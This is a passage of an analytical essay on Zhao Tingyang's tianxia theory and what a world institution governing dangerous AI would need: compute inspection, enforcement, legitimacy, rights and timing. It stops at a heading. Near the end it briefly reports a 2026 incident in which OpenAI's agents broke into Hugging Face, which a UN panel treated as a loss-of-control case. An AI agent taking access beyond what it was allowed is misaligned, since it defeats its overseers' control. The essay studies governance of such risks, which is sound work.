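Zhao and colleagues record that he feared political authority because it can turn into dictatorship, but considered the public no safer, since dictators were members of the public before they took power. He hoped for institutions that would make cooperation benefit everyone, but admitted that he had no practical strategy for creating them. He said the worry would kill him if he were a politician whose job was to build a good society.

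Custom works best where people deal with each other often and notice who has cheated, as in the Chinese villages whose shared harvests Zhao admires. States have customs too. No government has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945, although no court could have punished the strongest governments for doing so. But customs take a long time to form, and a rule on self-improving AI would have to work from the start. By Zhao's reasoning, the alternative is strong authority. Müller's idea of a centre that later steps back has some appeal, but someone would have to make it do so.

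### How strong would the centre have to be?

The Zhou kings had limited authority to enforce common laws. In his 2009 article, Zhao describes them supervising the domains and leading punitive expeditions against any that broke the common law. The king's army was larger than any one lord's, but a large domain and two medium-sized ones together could field seven divisions against his six. He could therefore punish a single offender but couldn't rule against the wishes of many lords. Zhao counts the threat of revolution as part of the design, because it discouraged the king from becoming oppressive.

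Nuclear weapons make that balance impossible to copy. The United States and Russia each have more than 5,000 warheads, so a world institution twice as strong as its strongest member would need more than 10,000. Even then it couldn't safely attack a nuclear power, which can destroy its opponent's cities with a small part of its arsenal.

Zhao imagines a much more modest centre for the future. In his exchange with Debray, he wrote that tianxia would have no king because "the system itself is king". He compared it to Switzerland, where the capital mainly coordinates and some citizens can't name the president. Debray asked which supreme court would enforce a world constitution and who would appoint its judges. He also argued that no federation forms without a dominating power.

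Swiss history supports Debray. In 1847 seven Catholic cantons refused to dissolve a separate alliance, and an army raised by the majority of cantons defeated them in less than a month, with about a hundred deaths. The modern federal state was founded the following year. Its presidency rotates every year among seven ministers, which makes the president easy to forget, but the federation commands an army and can enforce its laws.

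### Cutting off a violator

Zhao's work suggests that states could also enforce the rules by shutting a violator out of shared systems, though he doesn't present this as a means of enforcement. In Berlin he listed the material conditions for a tianxia system, which include the internet, AI, quantum technology, controlled nuclear fusion and a possibly digital world currency. A state that depended on these shared systems would lose a great deal without them.

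He also thinks that a state seeking to dominate the rest now harms itself. In his 2024 interview, he argues that oppression produces resistance, and that the resulting disorder eventually brings down the dominant power too. This may be true of empires, but some technologies could end the species before the dominant power falls.

Governments have already punished other countries by cutting off their access to shared networks. Banks arrange international payments through SWIFT, a messaging cooperative based in Belgium. In March 2022 SWIFT disconnected seven Russian banks because of the invasion of Ukraine. This made trade harder for Russia, but the war went on. SWIFT had also suspended Iranian banks in 2018, after the United States restored sanctions that the EU opposed. Whoever has the most influence over a network can use it to punish others, even when much of the world disagrees.

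The institution can shut a state out of particular benefits without contradicting "no outside", as long as the state remains a member, just as a prisoner is still a citizen. Zhao's prepaid rights offer a model, since an offender forfeits only the matching right. A state that trained forbidden AI might lose its supply of advanced chips but keep its vote and its access to medicines. Expelling it would create the kind of outsider that Zhao wants to avoid, and would probably end inspections there.

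Penalties are harder to reconcile with Confucian improvement, which requires every change to benefit everyone, because a state under sanctions loses. Zhao could answer that this requirement applies to the rule rather than to each use of it, since even a state that is later penalized benefits from the rule's protection against everyone else's AI.

Zhao proposes tying states together so closely that X loses whenever Y loses, but this would give X a reason not to punish Y. A country that buys most of its medicines from a violator will hesitate to support a trade ban. The best penalty would therefore hurt the offender a lot and everyone else very little. Withholding chips comes fairly close, though the companies that sell them would lose money.

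### The problem of companies

Companies build most of the world's leading AI systems, so an institution that could deal only with states would have a serious gap. Christian Neuhäuser pressed Zhao on this in Berlin, describing companies as the most perfect example of an organization that pursues its own interests in competition with others, which makes them look like the opposite of tianxia. He asked how the system could come about if companies resisted it, whether they could be turned into supporters, and who would organize large economic projects if the system had no room for them.

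Zhao, who had hardly studied companies, called these questions especially important but offered only a guess that future societies would combine elements of capitalism, socialism and other systems. Zarrow finds it surprising that Zhao says so little about capitalism in his main book, and notes that he leaves out the economic basis of a tianxia world.

The institution could give orders to a company's home government or to the company itself. A government may be reluctant to pass on an order if it relies on the company for taxes or military technology. Direct orders avoid that problem. For example, the European Commission can fine companies without going through their governments. Under the AI Act, the maximum fine for a developer of general-purpose models is 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. But the Commission has no police force, so if a company refuses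 to pay, national courts and officials have to collect the money.

A fine is also a weak deterrent when the prize is large. A company with a turnover of €100 billion might risk a fine of 3%, or €3 billion, for a lead in superintelligence. A licence that the institution could suspend during training would be more useful, because it could stop the danger instead of fining the company afterwards.

Enforcement could be easier because only a few companies supply the hardware for advanced AI. The Taiwanese company TSMC manufactures most of the world's advanced AI chips, and the Dutch company ASML is the only commercial supplier of the machines that print the finest patterns on them. Inspectors could use sales records from a few suppliers to trace most of the computing power used for advanced AI.

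### What enforcement would require for AI

The draft treaty by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, which relies on a coalition of states, shows what rules an enforcer might apply. It would prohibit training that takes more than 10²⁴ calculations and allow training between 10²² and 10²⁴ under supervision. The upper limit is a tenth of the EU's threshold for systemic risk, so it would rule out repeating the training of the best models of 2023.

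To find such projects, the institution would need to know who holds large amounts of computing power. Scher and colleagues would allow clusters more powerful than 16 H100s, a widely used AI chip from the American company Nvidia, only in monitored facilities. An H100 performs roughly 4 × 10¹⁴ calculations a second during training, so 16 of them would need about five years to reach the training limit of 10²⁴ calculations. Inspectors could therefore leave most small users alone and concentrate on large data centres.

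Inspectors at a data centre would count the chips, compare the total with a register and check what the chips had been used for. Researchers are studying a method in which the operator keeps a record of the training, and inspectors rerun randomly chosen parts to see whether the results match. A modest sample can be enough. If 5% of the record were false, 60 random checks would find at least one false part about 95% of the time, because the chance that all 60 would miss is 0.95⁶⁰, or just under 5%. Sampling also exposes less of a company's secret work to inspectors.

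Baker, Kulp and colleagues include help from whistleblowers among their methods of checking compliance, but they warn that verification itself needs safeguards against abuse and the concentration of power.

Inspectors would need a legal right to enter companies. METR staff gained close access to Anthropic's internal tools in October 2026 because the company agreed. A world institution couldn't depend on consent, since a company with a lot to hide would be less likely to give it.

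Inspectors who found a violation would have to suspend the training immediately and settle the details later. The institution could then withhold chips from the company and, if its government protected it, impose sanctions on the state. As a last resort, Scher and colleagues would let states disable a dangerous project. Acting against a nuclear power in this way could start the kind of war that Zhao wants a world institution to prevent.

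Enforcement would become more intrusive as AI research advanced. Suppose better methods cut the computing power needed for a dangerous system by two-thirds each year. A limit of 16 chips would have to fall to about five after one year, two after two years and less than one after three. Inspectors would then have to check ordinary offices, and perhaps homes.

The research ban that Scher and colleagues propose would slow this down, but enforcing it would mean monitoring what scientists work on. Investigating people's research ideas gives officials far more power over private life than counting chips in a data centre, which is much like inspecting a nuclear plant. The institution might have to choose between monitoring ever smaller computers and monitoring researchers.

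### A government nobody could leave

Zhao sees the danger of a tyranny built on technology. He told the Berlin meeting that the internet, once expected to become a free and democratic society, had instead spread prejudice, rumour and hatred, and left people's privacy and freedom open to violation at any time. He warned that, with AI, quantum computers and gene editing on the way, a new despotism ruling through technology was approaching. According to Zarrow, *All under Heaven* has more about how globalization and technology could lead to world autocracy than to a tianxia system.

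Zhao treats this danger as a reason for a world system, because he thinks political institutions have fallen behind technology. But his system would need some of the same tools. Officials could use a register of computing power to find illegal AI training, but also to identify critics who ran large computers. If they also controlled a single world currency, they could stop their opponents from buying food.

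People can sometimes flee a national tyranny, and other countries can oppose it. Albert Einstein was abroad when the Nazis took power in Germany in 1933 and never went back. Foreign armies later defeated the Nazis. A world tyranny would leave no foreign country to flee to and no foreign army to help. If it lasted forever, it would itself be a species-level catastrophe, because it would ruin humanity's prospects.

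Free movement is only a partial remedy. Zhao includes it in his account of the Zhou order, and Walter Pfannkuche told him that a world state would need both free movement and regional laws to protect minorities. These measures would let someone with a cruel local government move to a better one. If the world institution itself were cruel, they would still be under its rule wherever they moved.

In *Schmitt的思想是否可構成對普世帝國的批判*, Yang (2017) considers tianxia a form of universal empire and applies two objections from Carl Schmitt, a German jurist who joined the Nazi Party. The first is that someone has to decide when peace is threatened and how to respond. The second is that the ideal of peace cannot entirely prevent war and only makes it fiercer. Schmitt thought that people who claim to fight for humanity come to see their opponents as enemies of humanity, who deserve no mercy.

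Risks to the whole species make this objection stronger. If officials believe a data centre might kill everyone, they can justify almost anything to stop it, even on weak evidence. Zhao rejects Schmitt's view that politics depends on distinguishing friends from enemies, and under "no outside" an attack on a violator would be police work rather than war. But calling it police work wouldn't protect the people living near the data centre, who would still need limits on the use of force like those the laws of war set for fighting between enemies.

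### Zhao's safeguards and what they leave out

Zhao's design has two main safeguards. It divides decisions between voters and expert committees, and it lets states survive. The division of powers helps keep bad rules from passing, but it doesn't control what inspectors or police do when they enforce a good one. They could enforce an AI ban strictly against a rival's companies and ignore violations by a friend.

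The survival of states is a stronger protection, because they would keep their own courts and officials. In 2001, for example, the UN put Yassin Kadi, a Saudi businessman, on a list of suspected supporters of al-Qaeda, which obliged every state to freeze his assets. He had no world court to appeal to, but in 2008 the EU's highest court annulled the European measure against him, partly because he had never had a proper chance to answer the evidence. The Security Council created an independent ombudsperson for such cases the following year, and the UN removed Kadi from the list in 2012.

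Kadi had to rely on a court outside the UN system. A world institution with authority over AI should have its own court from the beginning, one that can reverse penalties quickly. Zhao never answered Debray's question about who would appoint the judges. If the institution alone appointed them, they might be too loyal to it, so states should share the choice, with no single state holding a veto.

The constitution would also need a fair way to remove officials. In 2002 the United States campaigned to dismiss José Bustani, head of the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons, whose inspectors check that countries have destroyed their chemical weapons. Member states voted 48 to 7 to remove him, with 43 abstentions. An international tribunal ruled the following year that his dismissal was unlawful, but he didn't get his job back. Officials may be afraid to inspect a powerful state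 if it can have them dismissed, but they could become tyrants if nobody can remove them. Requiring a public hearing before the court, and then the votes of well over half the members, would reduce both dangers.

In Zhao's account of the Zhou, the last resort is revolution, which advanced AI could make much harder. According to the traditional history, many Shang soldiers turned against their own king when the Zhou attacked. Tyrants have always needed soldiers and police willing to obey, and AI weapons could replace them. A world constitution should therefore forbid the institution from having autonomous weapons, and its inspectors should not command any armed force.

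The institution would also have to obey its own limits on AI. If it kept the chips it seized, or trained powerful systems to help its inspectors, it could become the only body able to build a superintelligence. States should have the right to inspect its data centres just as it inspects theirs.

These restrictions would leave the institution too weak to coerce a nuclear power on its own. It would depend on chip suppliers and on other states to act together, so a great power with its own chip factories might defy it.

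## What would make its authority legitimate?

A world institution too weak to coerce a great power would need governments and people to obey it willingly. They would have a reason to obey if its authority were legitimate, meaning that it had a right to make rules as well as some means of punishing people who broke them. Zhao defends this right on three grounds: human existence depends on coexistence, people accept the institution in their hearts (minxin), and its rules benefit everyone. His arguments support an institution that stops states from endangering everyone else, but they give much less support to one that decides what people need without asking them.

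Political theorists use "legitimate" in two senses. A government is legitimate in the first sense if its people accept it, and in the second if it has the right to rule, whatever they think of it. Propaganda can produce acceptance without creating that right, so popularity alone would not give a world institution the right to rule.

### The argument from existence

Zhao wants a starting point that nobody can reject by appealing to their own religion or culture. In the foreword to the German edition of his main book, he proposes to set values aside and ask only whether a way of existing can successfully continue. He argues that existence comes before values and that ethics has never refuted the claim that the strong eat the weak.

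Zhao gave the argument in Berlin, after Luise Müller asked whether fair terms of cooperation follow from the logic of cooperation or need a democratic choice. He began with the word "not", as Zhao and colleagues record. Existence alone, he argued, raises no questions, because all anyone can say about it with certainty is that what exists exists. Once people can say "not", they can imagine things being otherwise and have to choose how to live. He then argued that to exist is to try to go on existing, and that nobody exists except alongside others, so people who want to last need to be safe from each other. Since safety comes first, he concluded, rational people must accept Confucian improvement, under which nobody gains unless everyone does.

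People exist only with others. A baby left alone dies, and few adults could feed themselves for a year without help. But existing alongside others doesn't mean getting on with them, as wolves and deer show. The "others" also don't have to include the whole world. Japan's rulers kept out nearly all foreigners for more than two centuries, and the country survived. Modern technology gives a better reason to include the whole world than Zhao's metaphysics does, because no country could count on keeping out an engineered pandemic or a superintelligence.

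Zhao regards it as almost true by definition that people want to go on existing. Most do, but some put other things first. In *被自由误导的自由* ("Freedom Misled by Freedom"), an essay on liberty and rights, Zhao (2008) himself gives the example of Wen Tianxiang, a thirteenth-century minister for whom an honoured place in history was a truer need than survival. Wen refused to serve the Mongol conquerors, who executed him.

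The largest jump in Zhao's argument is from mutual safety to Confucian improvement, which requires that any gain for one state also benefit the others. During the Cold War, the United States and the Soviet Union avoided attacking each other partly because each could destroy the other. This safety was frightening, but it didn't require either state to make the other richer. Suppose state A builds a railway that leaves state B exactly as it was. B is no less safe, yet the railway fails Zhao's test because B gains nothing. He could answer that A's growing wealth might make B resentful or pay for weapons. But his test allows very unequal gains, which could be more dangerous than the railway.

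A wish for safety supports a weaker rule, that nobody may seriously endanger anyone else. That rule would justify banning an AI system that might kill everyone, but it would not determine who may impose the ban. If two rival institutions both promised to keep the world safe, the argument from existence would support them equally.

Zhao conceded part of this when he told Müller that his own argument provides only a theoretical starting point and no practical strategy, because human nature and circumstances have too many variables. He thought social change might be harder to predict than earthquakes or epidemics. People would still have to live under one particular institution, and they could reasonably ask why they should obey that one.

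### Minxin and the charge of circularity

Minxin could connect a particular institution to the people under it. In Zhao's view, conquest alone can't make a government legitimate, and a legitimate government can lose its legitimacy. In his 2009 article, he writes that this happened to the Zhou world government if it betrayed justice or abused its responsibilities.

It is hard to tell whether an institution has minxin, because a quiet population may be content or afraid, and a large protest may represent nearly everyone or only a noisy minority. Christian Neuhäuser asked Zhao how an institution could win minxin across the whole world, and what procedure could turn human rights into values that people everywhere accept. Zhao didn't propose a procedure. He described minxin as something that meets everyone's necessities and so wins general agreement, and said he regretted comparing it to the "general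 will", Jean-Jacques Rousseau's idea of what a people wills for its common good.

Walter Pfannkuche found a circular argument in Zhao's main book. Zhao starts from the idea that a system of rules is legitimate if everyone agrees to it. Because unanimity is impossible, he considers majority agreement instead. But democratic procedures can't guarantee the option that best serves the public and individuals, so he turns to minxin. Pfannkuche reads minxin as laws or principles that are good for everyone and that everyone would therefore accept. This brings back the unanimity that Zhao had ruled out as impossible.

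Zhao admitted that his argument was circular. He said he used to fear circular arguments but had stopped worrying, because perhaps no philosophical theory can avoid them, and logic is the law of mathematics rather than of life. He added that even mathematics has them, since the mathematician David Hilbert built his geometry on basic concepts that define each other.

The circularity in Hilbert's geometry is harmless. He never explains what a point or a line is, but his axioms state how they are related, for example that exactly one line passes through any two points. That is enough for mathematicians to prove theorems about them and look for contradictions. Minxin, however, is meant to distinguish legitimate institutions from illegitimate ones. Someone who asks whether a ban on self-improving AI has minxin, and is told that it does if everyone would accept it, still doesn't know whether the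 ban is legitimate.

#### Needs and wants

Zhao's better reply is that minxin depends on what people need, which may differ from what they want. He compares this to a teacher whose students don't want to learn something worth knowing. Needs are fewer than wants, so people who disagree about what they want may still need the same things. An institution could then have minxin without winning a unanimous vote, if its rules met needs that everyone shares.

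This breaks the circle if someone can identify needs without first asking what everyone would accept. Sometimes that is easy, since everyone needs clean water, even people who have never thought about it. But in his 2008 essay, Zhao concedes that needs are not always objective and that it can be impossible to separate them from wants, as the case of Wen Tianxiang suggests. AI would produce harder conflicts. A woman with incurable cancer might need a drug that only a more powerful AI could find in time, while her neighbour needed protection from that AI. Knowing that both needs were real wouldn't settle which should take priority.

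In the essay, Zhao also argues that if rights required unanimous and unconditional agreement, very few would remain, probably only the right to life. Even the right to property would fail, because the philosophers Robert Nozick and John Rawls disagree about what it includes, and communists disagree with both. Zhao means this as an objection to relying on unanimity, since a right to life alone would leave most of the problems of living together unsolved.

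Such a short list is more useful for a world institution than he suggests. A body that only prevented species-level catastrophes would protect the right to life, which is the right people are most likely to agree on. The world currency and tax rate that Zhao also wants have no comparable support. Still, people who all accept a right to life can disagree about whether a particular ban protects it.

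#### Who speaks for the people's hearts?

Someone has to decide what people need, and Zhao gives good reasons to be suspicious of anyone who claims to know. The 2008 essay discusses the British philosopher Isaiah Berlin, who feared that leaders who claimed to know best what is good would force it on everyone else. Forcing an alcoholic to stop drinking is coercion, even if it seems good for him. Zhao thinks Berlin drew the wrong conclusions about liberty but was right to reject despotism. He also criticizes Immanuel Kant for letting one person's reasoning stand for everyone's, because nobody has the right to decide for everyone. The same objection would apply to experts who announced what humanity needed.

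In Berlin, Zhao defended rule by knowledge differently. He argued that no existing constitution has had the consent of everyone it governs, and that because complete agreement is almost impossible, the system closest to it is one decided by reason. This conclusion doesn't follow, because a constitution that 80% of people have approved is closer to universal agreement than one that a committee considers rational but has never put to a vote, even if the committee's constitution is wiser.

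Since unanimity is impossible, Pfannkuche concluded more modestly that large societies usually have to make do with rules that most people support, and that they can reduce the danger of majority tyranny by getting everyone to take part in decisions. For this he recommended deliberative democracy, in which people discuss reasons with each other before they decide.

Zhao's own essay supports him. It distinguishes negative rights, which protect people from interference, from positive rights, which include the right to help decide what the negative ones should be. Zhao argues that this participation makes the negative rights legitimate. He adds that people who have peaceful ways to take part, such as democracy, will give up revolution. Participation would matter even more in a world with no outside, where nobody could show disapproval by leaving.

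The institution could therefore test minxin regularly by holding a secret ballot every ten years on whether to renew its powers and publishing the results by country. A narrow world majority that included almost nobody from Africa would be a sign that the institution had lost the hearts of a continent. The ballot would measure what people want, and Zhao might object that it missed what they need. But a ballot could go against the institution, whereas a judgment of people's true needs by its own experts probably wouldn't.

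### A ban that benefits everyone

One of the Zhou principles in Zhao's 2009 article is that a system is justified if it benefits the people of all nations. For a world institution, this standard has an advantage over minxin, because people can apply it to the results of particular rules. Whether a rule meets it can still depend on numbers that nobody knows for certain.

Take three states, A, B and C, that are considering a ban on a dangerous kind of AI. A leads in the technology, and the ban would cost it 2 units. B and C would lose nothing. Without the ban, there is some risk of a catastrophe that would cost each state 100 units, and the ban would remove that risk. If the risk is p, the ban is worth 100p − 2 to A on average and 100p to each of the others. These are the results for some invented levels of risk:

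| Risk without the ban | A's net gain | B's net gain | C's net gain | Confucian improvement? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | −1 | +1 | +1 | No |
| 1%, with B and C each paying A 0.6 | +0.2 | +0.4 | +0.4 | Yes |
| 2% | 0 | +2 | +2 | No |
| 5% | +3 | +5 | +5 | Yes |

At a risk of 1%, the ban fails Zhao's test because A loses by it. B and C can make it pass by paying A, as long as each pays more than 0.5 and less than 1. At 2%, A only breaks even, so the ban still fails. At 5%, everyone gains without any payments.

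The verdict therefore depends on who estimates the risk. A has a reason to argue for 1%, because it would then either escape the ban or be paid for accepting it. B and C have a reason to argue for 5%, which would give them the ban without paying for it. A's companies would probably hold much of the evidence. If Zhao's expert committees chose the figure, they would in effect decide whether the ban was legitimate, even though their job is to judge what is feasible.

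They would also have to decide how bad the catastrophe would be. If each state would lose 10,000 units, the ban would benefit everyone at any risk above 0.02%. Zhao thinks no prize can justify gambling with human existence, which suggests the loss is infinite. But then even a one-in-a-billion risk would justify a ban, and they could no longer use the calculation to tell a dangerous project from a nearly safe one.

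#### Paying a state to stop

The payments may be unfair, because B and C would be paying A to stop endangering them. They might also lead another state to start a dangerous project just to be paid for ending it. Whether the payments are fair depends largely on the baseline for measuring A's loss, which Müller had asked Zhao about. If the baseline is the current world, with A's project under way, the ban takes 2 units from A. If B and C have a right not to live under such a risk, the baseline is a world without the project, and the ban takes nothing that A was entitled to.

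Zhao's principle of internalization, that no state should push harms onto others, supports the second baseline. His Confucian improvement, measured from the present, supports the first and gives A a veto unless the others pay. He needs to say which principle takes priority. For species-level risks, internalization should, though B and C might still choose to pay A if that were the quickest way to end the risk.

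#### From benefit to authority

A rule can benefit everyone without giving its maker the right to impose it. Fire insurance may be a good bargain for every family on a street, but an insurer can't bill a family that never signed up. If the risk is 1%, then in 99 cases out of 100 A would give up 2 units to prevent something that wasn't going to happen, much like a family that pays for insurance and never has a fire.

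A family without insurance mainly risks its own house, whereas A also endangers B and C. Stopping someone from endangering others doesn't require that person's consent. This makes authority over A's dangerous project much easier to justify than authority over, say, A's tax rate. It also means the institution should have to show that the project is dangerous before it gives the order, unless waiting for proof would be too risky.

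### Who defines the common good?

The three-state case assumes that everyone measures gains and losses in the same units. Robin Celikates doubted that the world's people share such a measure. He observed that Zhao accepts a world of many peoples and cultures, so there will be deep political conflicts about the common good. A standard defined before those conflicts can't settle them, because people also disagree about the standard. He also asked whether minxin makes legitimacy depend on ethical rightness. If it does, tianxia would be a moral ideal rather than a political one.

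Zhao agreed that ethics can't establish political legitimacy. He said that tianxia puts political rationality first and that ethical values are only a by-product. He used "political rationality" to mean things like peace, stability, a world-scale economy and efficient technology.

His proposal to base values on the conditions of existence helps with the easiest cases. Communists and Catholics can agree that a technology likely to kill everyone is bad, even if they agree on nothing else. The proposal helps less when both sides' survival is at stake. Suppose a country facing an epidemic wants to use a powerful AI to find a treatment, and its neighbours fear losing control of the AI. They have to decide how much risk the country may impose on its neighbours to save its own people. That is a political decision, and Celikates's question of who would make it still needs an answer.

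### Better off but still dominated

Everyone can gain from an arrangement in which one party rules the rest, as Stefan Gosepath argued against Zhao in Berlin. He thought a clever ruler might use an effective ideology to make domination look justified, while others submitted in return for small benefits. In his view, Confucian improvement is better than the Pareto test, but it lacks a moral requirement that people gain equally or reach equal well-being.

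Suppose A's AI companies supply B and C with cheap medicines. In return, B and C let A choose their judges and then their police chiefs. Everyone becomes richer each year, so each step could pass Zhao's test if it counted only wealth. After ten years, A could cut off medicines to anyone who disobeyed. B and C would be richer and healthier, but they would no longer govern themselves.

Gosepath saw a similar danger in Confucian ethics, which compares a ruler to a father who knows what is best for his family. People who don't know enough to judge a ruler can't tell whether he is good, but if they do know enough, it is hard to see why they should obey him.

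Zhao accepted the criticism of hierarchy and said that one of his aims in rebuilding tianxia was to remove that hierarchy. He was less sympathetic on equality. He said that Confucian improvement doesn't promise everyone the same well-being, and that too much enthusiasm for equality could lead to the "heat death" of civilization, a term borrowed from the theory that the universe will eventually run out of usable energy.

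That answer addresses unequal wealth but not domination. B's people might accept being poorer than A's and still object to A choosing their judges. Zhao himself objects to a superintelligence that would rule people kindly. Such a machine could make everyone healthier and richer, and so pass a test that counted only these gains. If its rule would still be wrong, as he believes, then benefiting everyone in these ways isn't enough to make authority legitimate. Zhao could count self-rule as a benefit, so that a change that took it away would fail the test. But he would then have to apply the same standard to expert committees that can veto what people choose.

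Some critics suspect that China would be the dominant power. Ralph Weber thought Zhao's book implied that China ought to become the new core of the world order, and the American political scientist June Teufel Dreyer, whom Zarrow quotes, defines the tianxia system as a hierarchy of unequals with China at its centre. In his 2024 interview, Zhao called such fears "completely unfounded". He had told the Berlin meeting that someone from Liechtenstein or Brazil could just as easily have proposed the theory, and that no country can own tianxia because it must belong to everyone. *Is Zhao's Tianxia System Misunderstood?* (Xu Bijun, 2013) argues that many critics misunderstand his theory. Zarrow thinks some other writers on tianxia help justify Chinese expansion, but that Zhao clearly does not. He still faults Zhao for overlooking China's own imperialism, and argues that historically tianxia helped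 to make empire look legitimate and normal. Zhao's denial is credible as a statement of his intentions, but a powerful state could use his language without sharing them. People outside China would have more reason to trust the institution if its constitution prevented any single state from controlling its courts, budget and inspectors.

### Human rights on credit

Strong individual rights could protect people from an institution that most of the world supports. openDemocracy, a political commentary website, describes human rights as conspicuously absent from Chinese discussions of a new world order, except as a problem of Western cultural imperialism. Zhao does have a theory of human rights, which would replace natural rights, held unconditionally by everyone because they are human, with "prepaid" rights, a kind of credit that people keep by respecting the same rights in others.

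Zhao thinks natural rights give people claims on society without enough duties in return. He puts duties first because he thinks a duty logically produces a right, but a right doesn't strictly produce a duty. If everyone has a duty not to kill a man, then he has a right not to be killed. But the inference seems to work equally well in reverse, since a right not to be killed would mean nothing if others had no duty to respect it.

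Qiu (1997), in *Free Human Rights and "Laymanism"*, made this objection to Zhao's earlier 1996 version of the theory, in which people had to behave morally to keep their rights. Qiu cited Thomas Paine, who held that a declaration of rights is also a declaration of duties, because each person's right is everyone else's too. He argued that a newborn baby has rights but can't perform any duties. He added that moral standards vary, so officials could use them as an excuse to take rights away. He thought human rights were for ordinary people, including selfish and ungrateful ones.

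Prepayment answers the point about babies, because they receive their rights before they can do anything to earn them. It also protects people who are too ill to contribute to society, as long as their only duty is to respect other people's rights. But in his 2008 essay, Zhao argues that a legitimate right also commits its holder to do something positive in return, as a burden to balance the benefit. A world institution that enforced this would threaten the people who most need rights, as Qiu had warned.

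Punishing people by taking away the right they violated is also dangerous. A torturer would lose the right not to be tortured, and a murderer would lose the right to life. Yet Zhao told the Berlin meeting that he supports abolishing the death penalty, so he seems unwilling to apply his rule to the most obvious case. A wrongly convicted person could also lose a right that no court could give back.

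The problem is worse when the institution brings the charge. Suppose it accuses a scientist of secretly training a forbidden AI. Its officials might say that she has put every life on Earth at risk and so has given up her own right to life. Her rights ought to protect her from this kind of reasoning. A world constitution that used Zhao's scheme should therefore make some rights impossible to lose, including the right to a fair trial and the right not to be tortured. It could still let a court take away her access to large computers.

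Neuhäuser asked which rights the system would contain and whether they would give everyone equal moral standing. He worried that respect for diversity could become an excuse for practices such as sexism. Zhao answered that a tianxia system must respect each person's prepaid rights and leave every culture room to develop fully, but he called equality an unclear concept and didn't say what should happen when these aims conflict. His own scheme suggests that individual rights would limit what a culture may do. People hold prepaid rights from birth and lose them only by violating the rights of others. The 2008 essay counts education among the important rights, so a culture that kept girls out of school would be denying them a right they had done nothing to lose.

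## Could such an institution come about?

Zhao says the world doesn't yet have the conditions for a tianxia system, and he doesn't predict when it will. Some of the conditions he names, such as a world currency, could easily take longer to arrive than dangerous AI. The international bodies that exist in late 2026 can study and discuss AI, but none of them can forbid a state or company to build anything. A body that only inspected dangerous AI projects looks more achievable, because it could start work without most of what Zhao thinks a full tianxia system needs.

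### What Zhao thinks the world needs first

In his 2024 interview, Zhao says that building a tianxia system takes "specific material conditions, not empty and loud moral statements". He names five: further development of AI, an effective new energy source such as controlled fusion, a single currency, a single world tax rate, and significant changes in individual countries' political systems. His earlier list, from the Berlin meeting, was more technical and included the internet and quantum technology but not tax or domestic politics.

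Zhao doesn't explain why each condition is necessary, but his account of the Zhou suggests a reason. According to Zarrow, Zhao thinks the Zhou order declined partly because the royal house gave its vassals more than it received from them and eventually ran out of land to give them. A world institution with plentiful energy and its own tax revenue would be less likely to run out of benefits for its members.

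Only the first condition is close to being met. No power station yet sells electricity from fusion, and no government has offered to give up its currency for a world one. More than 130 countries and territories agreed in 2021 to a minimum tax rate of 15% for large multinational companies, but the United States later obtained an exemption for its own companies.

The institution would have to wait for the slowest of the five conditions, which could take a very long time. If each had a 50% chance of being in place by 2040, independently of the others, the chance of having all five by then would be 0.5⁵, or about 3%. The true figure could be higher because the conditions do affect each other. Better AI, for example, might speed up fusion research.

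A body that only governed dangerous AI could manage without most of them. The International Atomic Energy Agency pays its inspectors with contributions from member states, so it needs neither a world tax nor a world currency. Fusion power would give states one less thing to fight over, but inspectors don't need it to count the chips in a data centre.

Domestic politics is the hardest condition to do without, because governments would have to let foreigners into some of their most valuable companies. They may not need a new political system to do this. In 1987 the Soviet Union agreed to let American inspectors into its missile bases while it was still a one-party state.

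### The timing problem

Zhao wants tianxia to protect humanity from dangerous AI, but he also lists advanced AI among the things tianxia needs. If he means the same kind of AI in both cases, the institution could be created only after the danger it was supposed to prevent had appeared.

His distinction between tools and self-conscious machines offers a solution. The AI that helps build the institution could be a tool, and the institution could still prohibit self-conscious machines. Limited AI could translate a debate among voters across hundreds of languages, search satellite images for undeclared data centres, or check whether a company's training records match its electricity use. These jobs don't require superintelligence, and today's systems can do much of this work.

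AI may become hard to control before it becomes anything like Zhao's superintelligence. The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI examined the break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents. In the panel's statement on its findings, *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), co-chair Yoshua Bengio said people could lose control of an AI system if it has a goal its makers didn't intend, it can act on that goal, and nothing around it stops it. All three conditions were present in the break-in. The panel didn't predict a severe loss of control, but it found that stopping this incident did not guarantee that people could reliably control AI agents. There may be only a short period in which AI is good enough to help an institution and still easy to restrain.

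Limited AI also can't supply the agreement of governments. Inspectors with excellent software still need permission to enter the building.

#### How long is there?

Nobody knows when AI will become too dangerous for separate states to manage. As an illustration, suppose it could happen as early as 2030 or as late as 2050.

President Dwight Eisenhower proposed an international atomic energy agency in December 1953, and it was established in July 1957. At that pace, a similar agency for AI proposed now would exist by the middle of 2030, barely in time for the earlier date. It might still be weak, since the atomic agency got the authority to inspect all nuclear material in most member states only in the 1970s.

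A common currency takes much longer. Six countries in western Europe agreed to pool their coal and steel industries in 1951, and the union that grew out of that agreement launched the euro in 1999. The same 48 years starting in 2027 would end in 2075, long after even the later date. If the institution had to wait for Zhao's currency, it would probably come too late to govern AI.

Policymakers need scientific evidence to govern AI, but by the time it is clear, they may no longer be able to act on it. Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026) describes this as the central difficulty the panel identified. An inspectorate that started 20 years early would waste money and might prepare for the wrong danger, but one that started a year late might be useless. For a species-level risk, starting late is the worse mistake, so governments have reason to plan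 for the danger to arrive early, even if they think a later date is more likely.

### How would the world get there?

Zarrow's main complaint is that Zhao says "virtually nothing" in his book about how to reach its goal. He finds two implied routes. In the first, people change how they think and choose to improve everyone's position together. In the second, globalization and new technology bring about much of the change. Zhao argues that information networks turn monopolized knowledge into common knowledge, so powerful states gradually lose their advantage and competition between them becomes pointless. Zarrow calls this a passively optimistic reading of history.

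The recent history of AI supports Zarrow, because governments have worked hard to stop the technology from spreading. In November 2026 the US Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced chips, including chips in overseas data centres that Chinese customers can rent. The Reuters report *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (AsiaOne, 2026) quotes US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent as saying that China is probably many years behind in developing its own chips.

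If such restrictions failed, the spread of AI would make it harder for one state to dominate the rest, which would help Zhao's second route. But his prohibition would be harder to enforce, because more states and companies could build a dangerous system and inspectors would have more of them to watch.

#### The whirlpool

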